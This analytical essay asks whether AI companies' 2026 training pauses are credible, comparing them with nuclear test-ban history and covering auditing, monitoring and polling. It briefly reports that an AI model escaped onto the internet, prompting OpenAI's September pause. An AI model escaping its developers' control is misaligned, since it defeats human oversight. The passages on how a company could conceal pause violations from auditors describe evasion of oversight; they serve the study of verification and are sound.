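| Chosen sacrifice | A dated decision to wait when the run was ready; later release dates and sales forecasts revised to match | A finished model that arrives on the date first planned |
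| Chip shortage | Late deliveries; rationing of customers; a restart as soon as chips arrive | Training chips left idle or lent to safety teams |
| Incident | A stop order within days of the incident; repairs that match the failure | A decision to wait that came before the incident |

The finished model's delivery date is particularly useful evidence, because a company that has really lost six weeks should have trouble delivering on time. It isn't conclusive, since engineers sometimes make up lost time and projects often run late for other reasons. Start dates are easier to manipulate, because a company that expects to announce a pause can plan an ambitious start date and then miss it on purpose.

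A company that pauses after an incident may give up as much as one that pauses freely, but outsiders learn less about its general willingness to stop. OpenAI's September pause halted more kinds of work than Anthropic's November delay did, but a model had just escaped onto the internet, and even a company with little interest in safety might have stopped to fix the flaw that let it out. The November delay would be better evidence of Anthropic's preferences, provided that nothing had forced it.

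Nolan reports rumours from the weekend before Amodei's essay that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. They are a poor explanation for the delay, because Anthropic had told investors about the delay a month earlier. The rumours would matter only if the supposed discovery, or some other internal alarm, dated from before 26 October.

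### The size of a six-week delay

Suppose that Anthropic was ready in November and that the delay stopped all its progress for six weeks. How much would it have lost?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, the best score rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks (14 × 6/52).

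Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length was doubling roughly every four months. Four months is about 17.3 weeks, so in six weeks the length grows by a factor of 2^(6/17.3), or about 1.27. If work stopped for six weeks, a model that would have reached ten-hour tasks by the end would manage tasks of just under eight hours instead.

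The two-week halt that OpenAI announced in August amounts to a loss of at most about 0.5 points on the index and a factor of 1.08 in task length. For its 11-day pause in September, the maximum loss is 0.4 points and a factor of 1.06. The September pause probably came closer to its maximum loss per day than Anthropic's delay did, because OpenAI had also stopped much of the internal use of its best models.

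Whether six weeks is a lot depends on the lead over the next competitor. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the Associated Press. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, so Amodei's word for the delay, "substantial", is fair in that race. It overstates it somewhat in the race with China, where six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead and about an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

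These figures are upper bounds for a company that advances at the average pace of the frontier, because pretraining is only one source of progress. While the large run waits, researchers can test new methods on small models, improve their data and give existing models more reinforcement learning. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The large run may then start in January with a better method than it would have had in November, which would recover some of the lost time. If Anthropic was advancing faster than average, the upper bounds are higher, but the same work still reduces the loss.

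The deductions could be very large. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities if other research continued. The median estimate was two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, and any such forecast rests on many uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. Still, the estimate is only about a fifteenth of the six weeks, so the simple arithmetic may overstate the delay many times over.

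According to the same model, Anthropic's promised 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones could matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a rapid takeoff, as AI did more and more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by a 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and now judged that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of self-improvement and the danger point, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower, presumably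 because older models would keep helping with research during each wait.

Lifland and Häggström measure what the public gains, but a company can lose more than the public gains. If a customer signs a two-year contract with a competitor because Anthropic's model is six weeks late, Anthropic loses that revenue even if the world's most dangerous model arrives only three days later than it would have. The lost contract counts as evidence of sincerity, though the delay may be almost useless as a safety measure.

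In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. The main example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The four-month hold was probably a larger sacrifice than the pretraining delay, because it lasted almost three times as long and customers could not buy the model in the meantime, but it attracted much less attention.

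### The share price on 30 November

Investors' reaction is an uncertain measure of what a pause costs, even though they have money at stake. Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 on the day of Amodei's essay and closed at $106.45. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market alert, gives the previous close as $91.88, which matches the reported 15.9 percent rise. Tech Trenches concluded that investors had not treated six weeks as a cost, though the blogger admitted not knowing how much of the rise was due to the essay.

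There were plenty of other reasons for the rise in Anthropic's shares. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent that day, and Anthropic's shares had already gained 10.98 percent the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026), published the same day, attributed the gain to a rebound in AI stocks and noted that Anthropic had lost 26.5 percent in its first four days of trading. MSCI was also adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

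Traders also had news about revenue. Seventeen minutes after the market opened, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed a gain of almost 9 percent to rumours of strong November sales and an analyst's forecast that annualised revenue would grow about 10 percent in the month. It did not mention the pause, which MarketBeat's alert listed as bad news for the shares. Three days later the price reached a record $122.18, in a rally that had begun before the essay, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

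So much was happening at once that investors could easily have expected the delay to cost the company a lot without this being visible in the share price. The company was worth about $1.2 trillion at Friday's close, so an expected cost of $12 billion would have lowered the shares by 1 percent, and nobody could detect that on a day when they rose by nearly 16 percent. Attentive investors also already knew about the delay from the prospectus, so they had little reason to revalue the company when Amodei repeated it.

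Even a rise in share prices that clearly followed from the essay would be ambiguous. Investors might have thought the delay was a pretence, expected the proposed laws to hold back competitors, or believed the essay and concluded that better security made an expensive theft or lawsuit less likely. Only the first explanation would count against Amodei's sincerity. A better test would be a surprise pause on a day with little other news, with rival companies' shares for comparison.

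### Escape clauses and restart dates

An escape clause sets out when the announcer may resume, and it can greatly reduce what the announcer gives up. The Soviet clause of 1958 depended on what the other nuclear powers did. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic made a similar pledge in June 2026 that would have applied only if every rival also slowed down. The blogger said Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

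In the earlier calculation, 10 percent of insincere companies were willing to make the costly pause, and the pause lifted belief from 0.4 to 0.8. If an easy exit raises that share to 40 percent, 24 insincere companies will pause along with 24 sincere ones, and the pause will lift belief to only 0.5.

Yet a promise with no exit may be even less believable. Few people would expect a company that fears careless rivals to stand by while one of them overtakes it, whatever it had promised. The useful distinction is whether the exit depends on an event outsiders can see, such as a competitor's release of a stronger model, or on the announcer's own opinion. Anthropic's delay no longer depends on rivals, but it lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its own security and alignment. OpenAI likewise ended its September pause when it judged its own repairs good enough.

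A fixed restart date limits what the announcer can lose and lets it plan around the pause. Eisenhower's staff rejected a nine-month halt because it would have looked like the ordinary interval before the next tests. Anthropic's six-week pause is a minimum, though, and the company may extend it. A minimum is a stronger commitment than a maximum of the same length because the announcer gives up the option of returning early.

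Anthropic's decision in January should therefore be informative whether it extends the delay or starts on time. If it extended the delay while a competitor was about to release a stronger model, it would be accepting a loss that it could not have calculated in November. If it starts on time, it either finished the security work or set an easy standard. Outsiders could more easily tell which if Anthropic had published a list of the required work before the delay began.

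### When power or people change

A company can make a substantial sacrifice today and still leave people unsure how it will behave in two years. Patell and Guest give two reasons, which they call the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem.

The power-shift problem is that the gains from breaking a promise may grow much faster than the penalty. Suppose that going back on a pause would cost a company $20 billion in lost customers and staff. That would deter it from an early restart worth $5 billion, but not from one worth $1 trillion. Patell and Guest are concerned with a country whose AI gives it a decisive advantage over all others. Such a country might no longer care what the others think of it, and sums that seem enormous now might look trivial after an economic boom driven by AI. A company close to building superintelligence could be in a similar position. A six-week delay during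 a close commercial race is evidence of how the company behaves in such a race, but it may not show what the company would do when it is close to superintelligence.

The type-shift problem is that the people behind a signal can change. Formal models of signalling usually assume that the sender has a fixed character, or "type", which the signal helps to reveal. But governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach. Companies change too. Anthropic acquired public shareholders in November, and OpenAI has lost several senior safety staff.

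A rough calculation shows how quickly this can reduce trust. Suppose that after a costly pause, the audience believes a company is sincere with probability 0.8. Suppose also that each year there is a 20 percent chance that sincere leaders become insincere or are replaced by insincere ones, with no chance of change in the other direction. After two years the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

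Patell and Guest think restraint can still help despite these problems. Other governments are unsure whether AI will ever give one country a decisive advantage and whether the United States would abuse it, so modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from doing something drastic. The reassurance may also only need to last until they catch up. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, none of them sufficient alone, and keeping in regular contact so that each side has recent evidence of the other's intentions.

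AI companies would provide recent evidence by repeating their restraint as their models improve. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this, since it applies to each new frontier model. Two weeks without the best model should also mean losing more research over time, as models do more of the work. That partly addresses the power-shift problem, and each new wait would give evidence about whoever was then in charge. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, so the company remains free to end it just when the loss has become large enough to be convincing.

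## Whether outsiders can check that a pause is kept

A company gives up nothing by announcing a pause if it continues the work in secret, and some kinds of work are much easier to detect than others. In 1958 governments could detect a nuclear test in the open air fairly reliably, but they might mistake a small test deep underground for an earthquake. Negotiators spent the next five years arguing about these small underground tests.

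### What instruments could detect in 1958

An explosion in the atmosphere produces sound waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that all travel a long way. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account that the CIA released in 1993, Scoville reports that Eastern and Western experts agreed that a good network of listening posts could locate even a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) at heights of up to 30 kilometres. Aircraft could then collect debris within days to confirm what it was. The public believed that somebody would notice a Soviet test, and for tests that caused fallout, this was mostly right.

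A deep underground test gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The Western experts estimated that the seismographs of 1958 could both detect and identify 90 percent of underground events of 20 kilotons or more, half of those of five kilotons or more, and 5 percent of those of one kiloton or more (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

The experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to design a better way to detect tests. Their main method for telling explosions from earthquakes relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should move up first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop first at some stations. The experts wanted at least five stations to get a clear reading of each event, so detecting smaller explosions required many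 more stations.

The Western side calculated that monitoring one-kiloton explosions worldwide would require about 650 stations. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 and suggested that existing earthquake stations could fill the gaps. Western experts objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires in its own seismographs.

Both sides recommended a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which William Penney, the head of the British delegation, had suggested. Scoville mentions about 30 specialists per post, or some 5,000 people on land. The system would identify about 90 percent of seismic events of five kilotons or more. Soviet experts thought this would leave 20 doubtful events a year, and the Americans thought 100. Inspectors would have to visit each one and search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces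 Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. They would look for fresh tunnels or abandoned equipment, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought that if they also visited some smaller events at random, no violator could feel safe.

The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off several more in Nevada, and two of them gave useful seismic records. The waves were only about 60 percent as strong as Rainier had led seismologists to expect, and the first movement was harder to read. American officials discussed the problem at the end of December. A report attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* advised that the Geneva findings for five kilotons "apply more nearly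 to about 20 KT". James Fisk, who had led the American experts, explained that stations would still detect most of the same explosions but would have more trouble telling them from earthquakes.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might resemble five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, argued that a government could cheat by exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, which would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel put the likely factor nearer ten. Even so, a joint group of American and British officials concluded that such a cavity might hide tests from the Geneva network (State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*). Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them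 capable of cheating on that scale.

Much of this pessimism turned out to be wrong. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be confused with nuclear tests. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists knew the number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a modern network could record. Nobody ever built the Geneva system, but it would have worked far better than American negotiators thought necessary.

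In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each believed it could detect cheating by the others. They left underground testing legal, and over the next 30 years governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. An AI company could likewise promise to stop only the work that outsiders can see.

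### Gorbachev's moratorium and Nixon's renunciation

In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would not resume before January. He invited the United States to join. American officials called this propaganda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, complained that he had waited until the Soviet tests for 1985 were over, which was much the same complaint Eisenhower had made about Khrushchev.

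President Reagan declined to join the Soviet test moratorium, saying the United States was behind in perfecting its weapons. He offered instead to let a Soviet team watch an American test (NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*). In December Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors would be welcome if both countries stopped testing. Reagan still refused a moratorium. But according to *Time*, Gorbachev's offer persuaded Reagan, who had flatly refused to discuss a test ban, to propose a meeting of experts on verification.

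A private group moved faster than either government. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the aim as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. By mid-July American scientists had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986)).

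On 1 August an unexplained tremor occurred near another Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Recordings from the surrounding region were inconclusive, but those from more distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake, according to Smith in *Geosciences*. A government can be suspected of breaking a promise it has kept, and in this case data from good instruments removed the suspicion.

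The seismic project did not change what American analysts thought of Gorbachev's motives. When he extended the moratorium in August 1986, FBIS (1986), the American government's monitor of foreign broadcasts, judged that he was playing mainly to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. He may well have been, but the Soviet Union had still stopped testing. It resumed in February 1987, while the United States was still testing. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with restarting the stalled talks. That is plausible, though Gorbachev was making many other concessions at the time.

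President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, in November 1969, was much harder to check. He announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without waiting for other countries to do the same. It did destroy the stocks. But a laboratory that develops vaccines may use the same organisms and equipment as one that develops weapons, and no one can tell them apart with distant instruments. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme.

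Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better. This is one man's recollection, published 30 years after the event, and he had reason to excuse his own part in the Soviet effort. American deception may also have contributed to the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false stories of a secret American programme.

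An AI pause resembles both cases. Data centres are as easy to see as test sites, but outsiders cannot tell by looking what the computers inside are doing, just as they could not tell what was happening inside Nixon's laboratories.

### What an outsider can see of an AI pause

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so a release pause is easy to check. But during the pause, the company's staff may still be using the unreleased model every day and training the next one. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's October restart only when the company announced it three weeks later.

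Electricity use seems more promising, because utilities meter it and satellites can detect heat from cooling equipment, but it may not reveal whether a company has paused training. A company that stops a training run will probably use the idle chips to serve customers, so its total electricity use could be the same whether or not it kept its promise.

Observers may learn more from the pattern of a site's power use than from the total. In pretraining, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the site's power draw can rise and fall in a regular cycle. A grid operator with detailed readings might recognise this, unless the company smoothed it out with batteries or by running filler work on the chips. Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which from outside looks a lot like serving customers.

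Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's chip purchases from suppliers' accounts and customs records. The purchases show how much computing the company could do but not how it uses its chips, and a dishonest company can rent extra capacity through another firm. Like spending on compute, which is Cowen's measure, chip purchases are a better check on a slowdown over years than on a six-week pause.

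Job advertisements and staff profiles can show that a company is moving people from building models to security, as Anthropic says it has done. But a few dozen engineers could keep a training run going while hundreds of their colleagues changed jobs, and people with new titles may still be doing their old work. Headcounts also become less informative as models write more of the code.

The best evidence is in the companies' own records. The software that assigns work in a data centre logs which job ran on which chips, when, and for whom. An auditor could add up the hours each chip ran and compare the total with the number of chips installed and the electricity they used.

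Suppose a company has 50,000 chips and pauses pretraining for 42 days. The chips can supply 50,000 × 24 × 42, or about 50 million, chip-hours. If the auditor can trace 98 percent of them, about 1 million are unaccounted for, enough to run 1,000 chips throughout the pause. That is too little for a frontier pretraining run on this scale, but enough for many small experiments.

The company could also record a forbidden job as a permitted one. This resembles the wiring problem of 1958, because the party under suspicion owns the instruments. Auditors would want measurements that the company could not easily alter, such as those from sealed power meters or from chips that sign a record of their own activity.

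Even with perfect logs, people could disagree about which work breaks the pause. Seismologists in 1958 could often detect a tremor before they could tell what had caused it. Similarly, an auditor may see a large job without being able to tell whether it was research on safety, on capability, or on both. The Geneva experts could build their system around a threshold of five kilotons. An auditor of Anthropic's delay would need a similar threshold to separate the small-scale research that Amodei says will continue from the pretraining that he says has stopped.

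### Evaluators inside the company

Somebody who works inside the company and can question the engineers would have a better chance of telling such jobs apart. That is one attraction of the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. The other companies that signed the White House accord have agreed only to an external auditor, who need not have continuing access.

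An evaluator could find out whether Anthropic's next model was really ready to train in November. If she attended the meetings where teams compete for computing time, she would soon hear about any unannounced large training run.

So far, companies have publicly given more limited access. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and later estimated Anthropic's rate of progress. Both inquiries addressed particular questions, and neither confirmed that a company had kept a pause. As of early December, it is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has given any outsider the continuing access they promised. No evaluator is publicly known to have verified any of the 2026 pauses.

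Critics also doubt that the likely candidates are independent. Olson writes that many AI safety organisations employ former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, use the companies' models for free in their analysis and take money from funders worried about human extinction. He reports that METR's ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Friendship and free access might make an evaluator lenient, while a funder who fears extinction might prefer a harsh report. A rival company could reasonably fear that METR would be lenient with Anthropic and harsh with everybody else.

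Some people with Washington connections told Axios that they might start their own evaluation firms. They would have fewer friends at Anthropic and perhaps more in the administration. But they would still need to hire people who understand frontier training, most of whom have worked at a frontier company.

NRDC was hardly neutral in 1986 either, since it had gone to Kazakhstan to show that a test ban could work. Its bias mattered less because other scientists can analyse seismic records for themselves. An evaluator at an AI company will see trade secrets and may be able to publish little beyond a conclusion, so readers have to trust her. Companies could reduce the problem by admitting two evaluators, one chosen by their critics, and letting each publish a dissent. The Geneva experts accepted a similar arrangement for sampling flights over national territory, in which the country concerned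 would supply the aircraft and observers from other countries would be on board.

A competitor's engineers would be the most suspicious inspectors, but they would also learn how the company they inspected trains its models. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the same difficulty between states, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare.

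### How growing compute shortens the warning

Inspectors must find a breach early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how early that is for two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. He had in mind proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres.

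In his model one country leads and the other follows. The follower makes progress partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the time the follower needs to catch up is, in the simplest version,

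T = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, T is about 12 months. A follower with those values would have been only six months behind, so the leader has about twice as long to react as its lead suggests.

That warning time shrinks during the pause even if both countries keep their word, because they stop capability research but keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months but that, because of diminishing returns, its research capacity doubles only every 12 months. A follower that starts cheating after a year therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day, with the same gap to close. Catching up takes 12 months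 at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The time falls by less than half each year because the follower also relies on diffusion, which extra chips do not speed up.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if it is caught and the race resumes. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, which is less than 2.5 once *q* exceeds about 0.32. Monitoring can therefore be far from perfect and still deter cheating. In December 1958, Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, asked how airtight a control system had to be, and a Defense Department official answered that random inspections would give fairly good protection.

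As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat, and that costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, they reach that limit after 18.9 months of the pause, when the warning time has fallen to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. The agreement can last only until month 10.9 if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, they gain more from cooperating and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

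The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, as he acknowledges. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which would have been a doubtful assumption for nuclear test monitoring. In his model, monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. If inspectors carried ideas from the leader to the follower, diffusion would speed up and the warning time would be even shorter.

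His model also treats the follower overtaking the leader as a decisive loss, though in his own main scenario it is not obviously one. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build an AI better than the top human experts in every field. In that case, how soon the follower overtakes matters only if a temporary lead is worth having, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

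Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would look different from civilian AI, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. Other states could watch the construction by satellite and would learn only what they could have found out anyway. They think political will is a bigger obstacle than detection.

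Katzke and Futerman also think cheating would be less tempting than Gan does. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one-ninth. The payoffs for racing are low because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy at home, even for the winner. Gan gives the highest payoff to a state that cheats successfully. Gan's view is closer if governments believe they could control the AI they built, because they would then have a reason to cheat and a pause would need much better monitoring.

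Satellites help most when a state has to build something new. By 2026 the leading companies already had enormous data centres, and they used the same chips to serve customers and to train models. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control to fail for general-purpose AI, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and people will depend on it everywhere. Claude and Astra are general-purpose products, and they are also steps towards later systems. Katzke and Futerman also concede in a footnote that detection would be harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or needed much less computing. The chips that Gan's clock runs on are visible to everyone, and each country has a legitimate reason to install them.

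Growth in computing hardly matters for a pause as short as Anthropic's, because on Gan's assumptions research capacity rises by only about 8 percent in six weeks. The size of the lead matters much more. Gan finds that a rival six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. With a three-month lead, which is closer to Amodei's description of the American companies, the same formula gives about 2.6 months. If those companies agreed to pause together, an auditor who visited every three months might discover a breach only after the company that broke the agreement had caught up.

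## How distrust and past conduct shape what audiences believe

If an auditor confirmed that Anthropic had done no pretraining in December, customers, legislators and competitors would read the same finding with different opinions of Anthropic, and some would distrust the auditor too. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how much such opinions affect what people believe, mostly by asking people about arms control and foreign adversaries.

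### One disarmament plan with three authors

In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues at Stanford asked pedestrians what they thought of a nuclear disarmament plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once and eliminate the rest over the next fifteen years or so. Gorbachev had proposed this a little earlier, but it had attracted little attention in America. The researchers told some people that the plan was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Reagan's, and others that unnamed strategy analysts had written it. They counted only the answers of people who said they had never heard of the plan.

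When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent said it would favour the United States or treat both countries equally. The figure was 80 percent when they thought it came from the analysts and 44 percent when they thought it was Gorbachev's. Compared with crediting the analysts, crediting Gorbachev lowered the figure by 36 points, while crediting Reagan raised it by only 10.

The researchers called this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. They found it again among Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The students compared two compromises, an immediate sale of some of the shares and a full sale in two years if apartheid had not ended. They tended to think less of whichever plan they expected the university to choose. Among students who heard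 nothing about the university's intentions, 69 percent thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. That figure was 85 percent among those who believed the university was about to choose the two-year deadline, and 40 percent among those who believed it was about to choose the immediate sale.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet weapons than a Californian pedestrian did, and he was unlikely to propose something he expected to weaken his country. But a plan that is good for one side can also be good for the other. American officials had even less excuse in 1958, since they had considered a very similar halt of their own a week before they called the Soviet one propaganda.

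The street survey covered passers-by in one part of California, and most people know of it through Ross's later summaries. A study of a real conflict provides better evidence. In 2002, Ifat Maoz, Ross and two colleagues reported that Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it.

An AI company is not the public's enemy in this sense, and many people pay for its products. Reactive devaluation probably matters more between rivals, such as Anthropic and OpenAI or Washington and Beijing, and between Anthropic and the officials who have feuded with it. It should also affect Amodei's legislative proposals more than his six-week delay, because the pedestrians judged a plan that would bind their own side, while the delay binds only Anthropic. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pause announcement, randomly attributed to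 Anthropic, OpenAI, a Chinese company or a university. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### Costly reassurance and the people who need it

The theory of costly signals usually assumes that everyone agrees on what a signal costs. Kertzer, Rathbun and Srinivasan Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested that assumption with two survey experiments on the American public, using signals meant to reassure. The signals had the most effect on doves, who were already inclined to believe that another country meant well and became more confident of it. Hawks tended to dismiss the same evidence, so a costly signal could leave the two groups further apart.

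This complicates the earlier calculation, in which a pause that set a company back raised a sceptical audience's belief in its sincerity from 0.1 to 0.40. It assumed the sceptics agreed that a sincere company was six times as likely as an insincere one to make such a pause. Someone who suspects that Anthropic had a convenient gap in its schedule might think it only 1.2 times as likely, and their belief would rise from 0.1 to about 0.12. A longer pause will do little to persuade people who dispute that the company is losing anything.

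The experiments concerned foreign governments, and it is uncertain how well they apply to companies whose products people use every day. In the AI case, a "hawk" could be someone who distrusts AI companies, China, or both. Someone who trusts Anthropic but fears China may object to the pause because they fully believe the company has stopped pretraining.

### What people told pollsters in September

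Pollsters asked about the pace of AI in four polls between 13 and 28 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes Public First's poll for Politico. The other three appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The questions in the table are paraphrases.

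| Poll | Dates | Sample and margin of error | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries; ±2.2 points | Pause because AI is advanced enough, or continue for the benefits? | Pause 45–51%; continue 31–40% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 American adults; ±2.5 points | Should AI development stop or slow down? | Very few for a complete stop; a general preference for slowing down |
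| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 American adults; ±3 points | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%; bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 American adults; ±2.9 points | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too quickly 64%; too slowly 8%; right pace about 25% |

The highest figure comes from the question that is easiest to agree with, since a person can think AI is developing too quickly without wanting anyone to act. Support was lower when Public First offered the benefits of more powerful AI as the alternative. None of the four covered whether one company should stop while its competitors carried on.

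The polls also show that people can want a slowdown without trusting the companies that propose one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, although 69 percent had followed the news that those companies were calling for a slowdown. CBS News found that people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly on their own. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI. People seem to make an exception for the scientists. Respondents to the Politico poll considered researchers' warnings genuine, according to Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026).

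In 1958, people who feared fallout could welcome the Soviet halt to nuclear testing whatever they thought of Khrushchev. Similarly, a company that pauses AI development may find plenty of public support for slowing down and still gain little trust.

Opinion varies by party and country. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In the Politico poll, Trump's 2024 voters preferred a pause to continuing by 44 to 40 percent. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). A safety pause may therefore seem less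 necessary to many people outside the United States, though someone can like AI and still want it to develop more slowly.

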